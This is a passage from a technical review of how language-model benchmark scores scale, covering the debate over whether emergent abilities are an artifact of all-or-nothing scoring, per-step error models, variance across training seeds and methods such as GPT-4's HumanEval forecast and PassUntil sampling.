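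| 1,000 | 92% | 94% | 65% |

In the last row, the four-of-five score is higher than the average fraction of right parts. When the threshold is high, a rule that allows one mistake can be easier to satisfy than getting a single part right. If each part is right 90% of the time, at least four of the five are right 92% of the time.

Raising the threshold increases the crossing scale even more than adding parts does. Moving the threshold from 50% to 90% replaces $\ln 2$, or 0.693, with $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105. At an exponent of 0.3, that multiplies the crossing scale by about 530, however many parts the answer has. To get all five parts right in 90% of answers, a developer needs about 114,000 times the scale at which one part is right half the time.

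If the scores are far enough above zero to measure, a forecaster can fit −log(score) without knowing how many parts an answer has. The negative logarithm of the all-or-nothing score is $L\,A\,s^{-\alpha}$, a power law with the same exponent as for a single part. The number of parts, $L$, changes only the height of the curve, which the fit estimates anyway.

One of the curves for the MATH forecast was of this kind, so the number of parts in an answer cannot explain why that curve overshot Minerva's size by almost twelve orders of magnitude. Better methods or an exponent that changed with scale could explain the overshoot.

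### A later rise, but no steeper

Under this formula, all-or-nothing scoring makes progress come later. It doesn't make progress look more sudden, although people often say it does. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for scale, requiring five correct parts instead of one moves the curve to the right by $\log(5)/\alpha$ and doesn't change its shape.

A jump appears because the curve of score against model size rises abruptly from zero and then approaches 100% slowly. If the tested models lie on the upper stretch of the curve for getting one part right, the fraction of correct parts rises gently with size. The same models may lie at the bottom of the curve for getting all five parts right, where the score climbs from near zero to a noticeable level within a few model sizes.

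Under this formula, the scoring rule alone cannot turn a slowly falling loss into a steep rise in score. The curve is steepest at a score of 37%, where it climbs by about 0.85α per tenfold increase in scale. That is 25 percentage points for an exponent of 0.3, but only 6 for 0.076, the exponent for parameters that Kaplan and colleagues found on general text. So if a score rises by 50 points over a tenfold increase in scale, either the loss on each part is falling with an exponent of at least 0.6 or the power law has changed slope.

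### A floor on each part

A floor that hardly affects a single part can put a long answer out of reach. If the loss on each part cannot fall below $E$, the all-or-nothing score can never exceed $\exp(-L\,E)$, and the crossing scale becomes

$$s^* = \left(\frac{A}{\ln(1/\tau)/L - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With an irreducible loss of 0.05 per part, even an infinitely large model gets each part right only 95% of the time. This limits its score to 52% on answers with 13 parts and 49.7% on answers with 14, so with 14 parts the score never reaches 50%. With three or more parts, it never reaches 90%.

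The delay grows with the number of parts well before the crossing becomes impossible. At an exponent of 0.3, this floor moves the 50% crossing for five parts from 214 to about 740 times the single-part scale. For ten parts, the crossing moves from about 2,150 to 119,000 times that scale, and for 13 parts, from about 5,200 to 42 million times.

The ceiling on accuracy applies when the model samples each part in proportion to its probabilities. A model that always chooses its most probable token can be right every time, even if it never gives the right token a probability above 95%. So a floor on the loss is not always a floor on the error, and the forecaster has to estimate the error floor under the sampling method the benchmark uses.

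### The Stanford tests

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used the product formula to explain jumps in published scores, measuring scale by number of parameters. They argued that accuracy on each token improves smoothly and that the improvement looks sudden mainly because of the scoring rule. Tests with too few questions make it look more sudden by giving small models a score of zero, and a shortage of large models leaves gaps in the upper part of the curve.

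For partial credit, Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. For an answer of $L$ tokens, each right with probability $p$, this is roughly $L(1-p)$, so it falls in proportion to the error on each token. They acknowledged that tokens are not independent or equally likely to be wrong, but they wanted a model that reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

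"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared two ways of scoring arithmetic by the GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, scores jumped as models grew when the answer had four or five digits. Under token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size, and the distance grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

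They then generated more questions. On the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match, and each extra digit reduced accuracy by about the same factor.

If a test has too few questions, a model's score may stay at zero even as the model steadily improves. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time gets all five right 0.24% of the time. It has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, but would get about five right on a test of 2,000.

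These results are good evidence that scoring contributed to the jumps on two arithmetic tasks, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the scores. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the slope could change between them without being noticed. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared only the shapes of the curves, and did not fit a curve to the three smaller models and use it to forecast the largest model's score.

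For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published results. They searched BIG-Bench using an "emergence score", which divides the gap between a family's highest and lowest scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. A high value means that a few steps account for most of the rise. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed signs of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labeled by hand, jumps appeared under only four rules. More than 92% of those cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

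The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each scoring rule, because a rule used for most tasks would also account for most of the jumps. Rescoring the same outputs is a better test, and Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for LaMDA because its outputs were public. When they rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped, using the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right option.

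"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some jumps on BIG-Bench would appear by chance, because there are at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million. Multiplying its figures gives about 88,000, which is still enough for some jumps to appear by chance.

Finally, they created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. As small networks that compress and rebuild photographs grew, their average error fell smoothly, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. Networks that classify handwritten characters or digits improved smoothly on single images, but their score jumped when they got credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row. These results show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not how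 many of the jumps in language models came about this way.

In the preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they weakened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that language models may still have real ones. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. The published wording fits the evidence better. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

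### Does a part follow a power law?

The derivation assumes that the loss on one part falls as a power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues took from studies of loss on general text. But a model that always writes its most probable token is right only if the right token ranks first, and the loss does not determine the rank. A right token with a probability of 0.28 could rank first, or it could rank third, behind two wrong tokens.

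Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, therefore measured the ranks. For 24 models from the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, they counted how often the right next token was among the model's top $k$ choices. The negative logarithm of that share fell as a power law in the number of non-embedding parameters. The fit was close when $k$ was much smaller than the vocabulary, but the pattern broke down when $k$ was 20,000 or 30,000.

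For the first choice alone, the exponents ranged from about 0.05 to 0.13, depending on the text and the model family. They were usually close to the exponents for loss on the same text, which supports the step Schaeffer and colleagues had assumed. But with exponents this small, a model must be far larger to get a long answer right. At the largest of these exponents, getting five tokens in a row right half the time would take about 160,000 times as many parameters as getting one right half the time, and at the smallest it would take about $10^{14}$ times as many.

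A more lenient definition of a right token shrinks the delay. For Pythia models on Wikipedia text, the exponent was 0.079 when only the model's first choice counted as right and 0.196 when any of its top 100 choices did. This cuts the five-token delay from a factor of about 700 million to about 3,700. These multiples should not be applied to arithmetic, where the exponent may be quite different because a sum has only one right answer, whereas several words could often reasonably come next in an article.

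Yue and colleagues also modeled a run of $N$ correct tokens by raising the share correct for one token to the power $N$, and reported that the resulting curves matched their data. They say a longer run sharpens the transition, but in their formula, too, $N$ only moves the curve along a logarithmic axis. Their evidence is how well the curves fit, and they did not hold out the largest models to test whether the law could predict their results.

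In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) did hold back the largest model. They trained models that work entirely in images. Each model receives a picture of a problem and draws the next picture, with one more step of the solution written in. They trained models of five sizes, from 7.6 million to 458 million parameters, five times each from different random starting points.

Error was measured per step, and on arithmetic and factual questions a step was wrong if the new picture contained even one wrong character. The median error fell from 17.4% in the smallest model to 6.4% at 130 million parameters, with an exponent of 0.36. Extending the curve to 458 million parameters gave a forecast of 3.81%, and the measured error was 3.74%. On a task of tracing tangled curves, the exponent was 0.34, the forecast was 12.6%, and the measured error was 13.6%.

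The test did not extrapolate far, since the hidden model was only 3.5 times larger than the largest one in the fit. Some of the precision on the text tasks was also luck. When Chu and colleagues resampled the training runs, the 90% interval for the forecast's relative error ran from −26% to +23%. The study still made a real forecast of a per-part error, which the earlier studies had not done.

Every step in this measurement started from a correct picture, so the error is the chance of failing when all the earlier steps were right, which is the error rate to use in a multi-step forecast. Zhao and Ren point out that if $q$ is the chance of getting a step right after getting all the earlier ones right, the chance of getting $r$ steps right is $q^r$. The steps don't have to be independent, but $q$ must be the same at every step. With the measured error of 3.74%, a four-step solution would be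 right 86% of the time and a 20-step solution 47% of the time. The forecast error of 3.81% gives 86% and 46%, so the difference between the two errors hardly matters even over 20 steps.

Chu and colleagues did not forecast scores on whole problems, but their results on three-step word problems show how borrowing the exponent from other tasks can produce a bad forecast. Accuracy rose from 3.7% at 7.6 million parameters to 47.8% at 33 million and 78.6% at 130 million. Over that range, −log(score) fell with an exponent of about 0.92. A forecast from the smallest model using the borrowed exponent of 0.36 would give 31% at 130 million parameters, rather than the actual 78.6%.

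The two sets of models are not strictly comparable, because the word-problem models had less than a third as much training. Even so, accuracy on the word problems rose too steeply for the smaller exponent, 0.36. It gained 44 points as model size grew 4.3-fold, from 7.6 million to 33 million parameters, while that exponent allows a gain of at most about 19. Either the individual steps improved much faster on word problems than on the tasks used for the fit, or the equal-parts formula does not describe these problems.

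### Objections to the scoring explanation

Wei and colleagues had tried partial credit before the Stanford researchers published their explanation. They scored three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers using every scoring rule that BIG-Bench provided for them, and the jump appeared each time. The rules included BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for words and phrases shared with the right answer, and BLEURT, a trained network that rates how similar two texts are.

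Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their simulations show that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a version of ROUGE, also change sharply in response to small changes in the error per token. BLEU combines the matches for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and the whole score is zero if no four-word sequence matches, so even a perfect three-word answer can score zero. A metric that gives partial credit therefore does not necessarily give it in proportion to how much of the answer is right. The simulations do not cover BLEURT, so they do not answer that part of the objection.

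The product formula does not explain the jumps on multiple-choice questions, because $L$ is 1 there and the formula predicts no delay. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute these jumps to the all-or-nothing choice between options. On a question with two options, the mark goes from zero to full even if the probability of the right one rises only from 45% to 55%. This explains a jump on one question, but the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions pass the halfway point at nearly the same scale, and the argument gives no reason to expect this.

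On three written-answer tasks, the loss curves that Wei and colleagues published for LaMDA had what they called an "elbow" at the scale where the scores began to rise sharply. If the elbow marks faster improvement, the model itself was changing there, and a single power law cannot describe the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may appear abruptly because of a real break in the power law, of the kind that Caballero and colleagues model, while others only seem to because of the metric.

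Du and colleagues made the most direct challenge in 2024, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted benchmark scores against loss on the training text instead of model size. On some tasks, models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, then began to improve. This happened under continuous measures as well as all-or-nothing ones.

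If that is right, replacing the scoring rule does not always reveal earlier progress, because on some tasks there is none. A forecaster who knows the critical loss can still use a scaling law to estimate when a model will reach it. But developers learn the critical loss by training models that pass it, so a developer whose models all still score at chance cannot determine it from those scores.

Berti and colleagues question token edit distance itself in a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). It is a doubtful measure of arithmetic because it ignores the size of an error. If the right answer is 7,903, then 7,904 and 1,903 are both one digit away, although one is off by 1 and the other by 6,000. A model can also earn partial credit without being able to multiply. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right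 by learning the single-digit multiplication table. Smooth progress on edit distance may therefore come from the easy digits, with no improvement on the digits that require carrying.

This objection does not apply to the larger test sets, which showed above-chance accuracy even under exact match. Overall, according to the survey, continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

### From a smoother measure to a forecast

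Even if some measure of a model's answers improves smoothly while the benchmark score is still near zero, a forecaster may not be able to use it to predict when the score will reach a threshold. The dispute over emergence often merges these two issues.

Many tasks have a smoother measure. Edit distance and the Brier score improved smoothly where exact scores jumped, and the loss on the right answer improved early on all six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined. Du and colleagues' results are the main reason not to assume that every task has one.

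It is much less certain whether these measures are useful for forecasting. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA's loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one. They attributed this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities, so that very small values pulled down the average log-probability less often. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong options separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. The loss on the right answer therefore improved steadily, but most of that improvement did not reflect a better ability to tell right options from wrong ones.

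A forecaster also cannot solve the problem by forecasting the smoother measure instead. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and someone who needs correct sums wants to know when all five will be right. Schaeffer and colleagues recognize that the best metric depends on what people value. They advise forecasters to prefer continuous measures where they can and to use large test sets where they need an all-or-nothing score.

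Converting accuracy on single digits into accuracy on whole answers requires an accurate exponent for the task, because the conversion magnifies small errors. Suppose the largest model so far gets half the digits right. A model ten times larger would get 71% of the digits right if the exponent is 0.30, and 68% if it is 0.25. Few people would call either a bad forecast of digit accuracy. But to get all five digits right half the time, a model would need to be 214 times the size of today's largest if the exponent is 0.30, and 625 times if it is 0.25.

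## Since 2023: parts that are unequal, fail together or differ between training runs

Even with an exact exponent for single digits, a forecast for whole answers could be wrong. The multi-part formula also assumes that every part improves at the same rate, all questions are equally hard, errors are independent, and two models of the same size, trained in the same way, get the same score. Since 2023, researchers have found exceptions to each of these assumptions. Unequal rates of improvement make the forecast scale too small, and mixed difficulty makes it too large. Because scores vary between training runs, there is no single scale at which models reach the target score.

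### Steps that improve at different rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proved that a chain of steps slows down as models grow if the steps improve at different rates. They measured scale in parameters. If the loss on step $i$ is $c_i\,s^{-\alpha_i}$, the all-or-nothing score follows

$$-\log(\text{score}) = \sum_i c_i\, s^{-\alpha_i}$$

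With a single exponent, this is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. With several, the apparent exponent at any scale is the average of the steps' exponents, each weighted by its step's share of the remaining loss. Steps that improve quickly soon contribute little to the loss, so the weight shifts to the slowest step and the apparent exponent falls. Hu and colleagues show that it falls at every scale unless all the exponents are equal. A floor acts like a step with an exponent of zero, which is the extreme case.

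Suppose an answer takes two steps, with losses of $2s^{-0.5}$ and $0.5s^{-0.1}$, and the largest model tested has scale $s = 1$. That model gets both steps right 8% of the time, and the apparent exponent of its total loss is 0.42. Extrapolating with that exponent predicts 80% success at a scale of about 315, but the actual scale needed is about 8,700.

| Scale | First step right | Second step right | Both right | Forecast from the slope at s = 1 |
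|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 61% | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 53% | 67% | 36% | 39% |
| 100 | 82% | 73% | 60% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 78% | 73% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 82% | 80% | 95% |

The forecast is only three points too high after a tenfold increase in scale, so a test on one hidden model might not expose the problem. But the forecast reaches 90% at a scale of about 1,900, while the true score doesn't reach it until about 6 million.

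The largest tested model did better on the step that ends up limiting the score than on the first step. A forecaster who looked for the weakest step at $s = 1$ would therefore have picked the first step, which is nearly solved by the time the score reaches 80%. A correct forecast requires fitting each step separately and adding up the losses. The scale at which the score crosses 80% then depends almost entirely on the exponent of the slow step. If that exponent were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the crossing would come at about $s = 3{,}400$.

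### More than one way to reach the answer

The curve bends the other way if a model has several methods for solving a problem and only one has to work. Hu and colleagues attribute such methods to different circuits, parts of a network that each carry out a particular computation. They assume that each circuit's loss follows its own power law and that the model does as well as its best circuit. The model's loss at any scale is then the lowest of several power laws, so the apparent exponent can only stay the same or rise as scale increases.

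Under this assumption, a forecast from small models overestimates the scale needed, sometimes enormously. Suppose a shallow method has a loss of $5s^{-0.1}$ and a general one has a loss of $20s^{-0.5}$. The shallow method is better up to a scale of 32, and over that range the score rises from 0.7% to 2.9%. Extending this trend puts 80% success at a scale of about $3 \times 10^{13}$, but the general method reaches it at about 8,000. If the model always does exactly as well as its best circuit, the general method can't be detected from scores below a scale of 32.

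Hu and colleagues looked for curves of this shape in eight BIG-Bench tasks on "unnatural in-context learning". The model sees four examples of an odd rewriting rule, such as turning 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!, and has to apply it to a new case. They tested models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and sampled up to 100,000 answers per question to measure very low pass rates. On five of the eight tasks, the apparent exponent rose with model size, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never produced a right answer, which left too few points to judge the shape.

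They conclude that multi-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration, because a chain of steps can only slow down. That is true if every step follows a power law, but if one step accelerates, the whole chain can too.

The evidence for circuits is also weak. A curve that blends two circuits fitted the scores better than a single power law, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two, and there were at most seven models to fit. Each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues fitted the curves to all the models, so they did not test whether the curves could predict a model left out of the fit. They call their check of the circuit explanation superficial, and they did not look for the circuits inside the networks. They sensibly warn that an unnoticed circuit may take over in larger models and invalidate any curve fitted to the early improvement.

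### Questions of mixed difficulty

Forecasters who know only the average success rate on a part usually raise it to the power of the number of parts. This predicts too low a score if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model gets each part right 99% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the other half. The average is 79.5%, so the formula predicts a score of 32% on five-part questions. The true score is 51%, because the model gets all five parts right on 95% of the easy questions and 8% of the hard ones.

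The mistakes are concentrated in the hard questions, where one mistake would have lost the point anyway. A forecast based on average part accuracy therefore underestimates the score and puts the crossing too late. The error is always in this direction because averaging the fifth powers of several accuracies never gives less than the fifth power of their average.

How much too late the prediction is depends on the threshold. If all questions are equally hard, a score of 50% on five-part questions requires 87% of parts to be right. In the example, where the easy half of the questions stays at 99% per part, an average of 77% is enough. For a score of 80%, the requirement is 95.6% if all questions are equally hard and 95.4% in the example, so the correction is very small. The easy questions can supply at most half the points, so a high score also requires correct answers to many of the hard ones.

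A mix of easy and hard questions can also produce a curve that looks like accelerated emergence. Suppose the loss at scale $s$ is $0.5s^{-0.3}$ on half the questions and $10s^{-0.3}$ on the rest, so that the loss on every question falls with an exponent of 0.3. The apparent exponent of the average score is about 0.11 between scales of 1 and 10, and rises to 0.23 between 1,000 and 10,000. It is lower at first because scores on the easy questions have little room left to rise while scores on the hard ones are still near zero.

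This is an alternative explanation for the acceleration on the five tasks. Hu and colleagues fitted only the average score on them, because they thought questions written to test a single skill might not vary in difficulty. On programming problems, they found that individual questions started from different scores and improved at different speeds. Fitting the in-context tasks question by question would show whether the acceleration is real, though 20 questions per task is a small sample.

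### Errors that depend on earlier ones

Multiplying a constant success rate can give wrong predictions even when the questions are equally difficult. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts in eight kinds of repetitive task, including arithmetic and reversing lists. They report that a constant, independent chance of error per token does not fit the results well, and their analysis suggests that errors at different positions are correlated.

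They propose instead that small errors accumulate in attention, the mechanism by which a network selects earlier tokens to use, and that the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error passes a limit. Their formula has two fitted constants: a noise rate $r$ and the number of plausible directions in which the model can go wrong. With two such directions and a task of length $c$, it simplifies to

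$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{r\,c^2}\right)$$

Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then drops quickly. If a model scores 90% at one length, this formula gives 44% at twice that length and 2% at ten times, while independent errors would give 81% and 35%. A forecaster who extrapolates from short answers by assuming independent errors will be too optimistic about longer ones, except at extreme lengths, where both predictions are close to zero.

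The formula fitted most of the tasks closely, but it was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one. Raju and Netrapalli varied task length but not model scale, so their results do not give a crossing scale. Calculating one would require knowing how the noise rate falls as models grow.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how accuracy changes from one step to the next. In each turn, the models received a word, looked up its value in a list in the prompt and added that value to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by the 15th turn. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, more than half its runs would have been free of mistakes through turn 68.

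The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they put into it, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. With no errors in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but the drop was smaller for larger models.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a step's accuracy matters only in runs with no earlier errors. First-step accuracy overestimates that figure for later steps, while the average accuracy on later steps underestimates it, because the average includes runs that had already gone wrong and were more likely to go wrong again.

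### When the steps are predictable and the answer is not

A Korean benchmark gives a direct comparison between forecasts for steps and forecasts for whole answers. For *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote programs that generate questions about Korean customs together with worked solutions. In one question, someone says on a national holiday in 1993 that their birthday was two days earlier, and the model must give the lunar calendar date three days after that birthday. Date questions like this take five steps, and questions about zodiac signs take up to seven.

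Models trained with less compute scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above a certain amount of compute. GPT-4o compared each wrong answer with the worked solution to find the step where the answer went wrong. Son and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the accuracy at each step, leaving out the five best models. On both kinds of question, the lines correctly predicted how those five would do at every intermediate step but failed at the last one. On the zodiac questions, the last step is only a simple division.

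Division is not a new ability for such models, so Son and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated over the steps and made the final score look emergent. They expect that splitting the tasks further would reveal steady improvement throughout. But errors accumulate through the middle steps too, so the forecasts should have worsened gradually before the end. The researchers did not check whether multiplying the step accuracies gives the final score.

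A simpler explanation may be that the smaller models' final scores were near zero, where a straight-line forecast can be far too low, as it was for MATH. The test also had only 50 examples of each kind of question, so a score of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 points.

Son and colleagues could at least examine the steps, because their program had written them down in advance. In the Windows on Theory post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that examining the steps is often impossible. He compares emergence to an athlete learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. The height of the jumps increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly, so a coach who records the heights can predict the success.

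The smoother measure helps here because the coach knows what to measure and how much of it is needed. Barak points out that in many reasoning tasks, the model has to get several subtasks right in sequence, and people may not know how to divide the task into predictable subtasks until somebody has solved it. Forecasters can't estimate the subtasks' exponents without first identifying the subtasks. Even an exact forecast of a model's loss may therefore not be enough to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

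Barak's own research on parity illustrates the difficulty. In a parity task, a network has to learn whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions in a string is odd or even. Its error and loss both drop suddenly during training. The weights on the hidden positions grow more gradually and so provide a smooth measure of progress, but only someone who already knows those positions can compute it.

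### The same model trained twice

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they cannot tell how much of the change between sizes is luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models of each size that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They used 200 seeds per size on an addition task and 250 on a counting task. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

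At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that learned to handle the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. The most common score therefore jumped at a particular size, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs scoring above 20% also grew gradually, except for a jump between two-layer and three-layer networks. On the counting task, the researchers could pick one seed whose scores rose almost linearly with size and another whose scores jumped.

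Zhao and colleagues then checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token of the right answer, then averaged these values over all sums. This measure changes smoothly whenever the token losses do, so it cannot create a gap by itself. The runs still formed two groups, so exact-match scoring does not explain the whole effect.

There was also a real minimum size, since networks with a single layer never learned to count beyond the lengths they had trained on, however wide they were. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did. A developer who trains one model per size will probably find the size at which most runs succeed and may mistake it for the minimum.

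Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it by partly resetting existing ones. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, set the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter runs split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs consistently scored around or above 25%. The split also appeared in the distribution of loss on MMLU across runs, but the distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak.

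This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. All the runs of a given size started with most of their parameters in common, and the gap between 0% and 25% mainly reflects whether a model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The result does not show that knowledge of the subjects appears at random.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten complete training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never managed to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten models did at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. The ability appeared at different points in training in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. The amount of training data needed to reach a threshold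 therefore varies by chance, as does the model size needed.

Even the probability of the correct token changed abruptly, staying very low and then jumping between two saved versions of the model. The jump coincided with the model learning particular attention patterns, such as looking back to the previous copy of the sequence. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the later attention patterns into the earlier version, it recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the earlier version performed worse mainly because it lacked these patterns. However, the tasks were elementary, and no model had more than a billion parameters.

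If runs do split this way, a crossing scale has to be a probability distribution. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes, and a developer trains one model of each. The chance that the first success comes at the smallest size is 10%, at the second 27%, at the third 38% and at the fourth 23%, which leaves a 2.5% chance that all four fail. A larger model can also do worse than a smaller one by chance. If the model of the second size succeeds, the model of the third size still has a 40% chance of failing.

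On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range of widths in which wider networks had lower average scores because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A forecaster fitting the average would have predicted a decline. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the probability of success separately from the score of a successful run.

Estimating that probability takes many runs. If one run in ten succeeds at a given size, there is a 35% chance that all ten runs will fail and the ability will look absent. Small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly, but at the largest scales a developer may train only one model. Even a correct forecast can then give only the chance that this model reaches the threshold.

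## 2023 to 2026: forecasting from models that still score near zero

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo pointed out in 2023 that models can improve steadily and still score zero on a short test. Suppose three models of increasing size get a typical question right once in 100,000 attempts, once in 10,000 and once in 1,000. If each model attempts 300 questions once each, there is a 72% chance that all three score zero, which would be compatible with almost any forecast of the scale at which a model will reach the target score.

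Those tiny pass rates (the probability that one sampled answer is correct) would be enough for a forecast if anyone could measure them. For example, if −log(pass rate) falls from 11.5 for the smallest model to 6.9 for the largest, which has 5.5 times as many parameters, the power law has an exponent of 0.3 and reaches a 50% pass rate at about 2,100 times the size of the largest model. But the measurements have to be fairly accurate. Overestimating the smallest model's pass rate by a factor of two lowers the exponent to 0.26 and raises the predicted size to about 6,200 times that of the largest model.

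Since 2023, researchers have tried to get a usable signal from models that still score near zero by sampling far more answers, training the models on the task, scoring several attempts as one, and showing them part of the solution. Sampling more answers measures the same score more precisely. The other methods measure something easier, so the forecaster has to assume how the easier score relates to the score from a single attempt without help.

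### GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind while it was training GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which a program marks each answer by running tests. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered the predictions before training finished. The curve was

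$$-\text{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute and the mean is over the problems. This is the power law in −log(score) from the earlier sections, applied to many problems at once. It has no floor, so it assumes that enough compute would make every problem in the set almost certain to be solved.

Taking the logarithm before averaging makes progress on hard problems visible. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%. Raising the second pass rate to 10% moves the average only to 50%, but it halves the mean of −log(pass rate), from 2.4 to 1.2.

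However, the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of samples. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, which has 23 coding problems, and the forecast for GPT-4 on that group was very close. OpenAI reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

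A registered forecast across three orders of magnitude of compute is strong evidence that the curve held for these problems. But OpenAI did not publish enough detail for anyone else to repeat the calculation. The forecast was also for the mean log pass rate, which does not determine the benchmark score. A mean log pass rate of −0.69 could come from problems that are all solved 50% of the time, for an average score of 50%, or from an even mix of problems solved 25% and 100% of the time, for an average of 62.5%. Forecasting the benchmark score also requires knowing how pass rates vary across problems.

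OpenAI also listed cases that the method could not handle. Larger models sometimes did worse on individual HumanEval problems, and the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, had collected whole tasks on which they did worse. One of these tasks asks a model to judge whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance on this task fell with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than they did.

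### Sampling until an answer passes

Hu and colleagues developed a version of this approach that others could check. Their method, PassUntil, generates answers to a question until $r$ of them are correct, counts the attempts $K$, and estimates the pass rate as $r/K$. Easy questions need only a few attempts, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones. To save computing, they set $r$ to 1 or 2 and usually gave up on a question after 100,000 attempts.

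With so few successes, the estimate is noisy and, on average, too high. If the true pass rate is one in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first success, $1/K$ averages about 6.9 times the true value, because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. Waiting for two successes reduces this to about twice the true value, and using $(r-1)/(K-1)$ instead of $r/K$ would remove the bias. The bias affects both the forecast and the large model's measured score, so a close match between them does not rule it out.

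A model sampled many times is also more likely to give a correct answer by luck. In Emoji Movie, a task where the model names a film from a row of emoji, Hu and colleagues removed titles that are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce them by chance. For the same reason, they did not apply the method to multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options gives a pass rate of 25%, which hides any small improvement.

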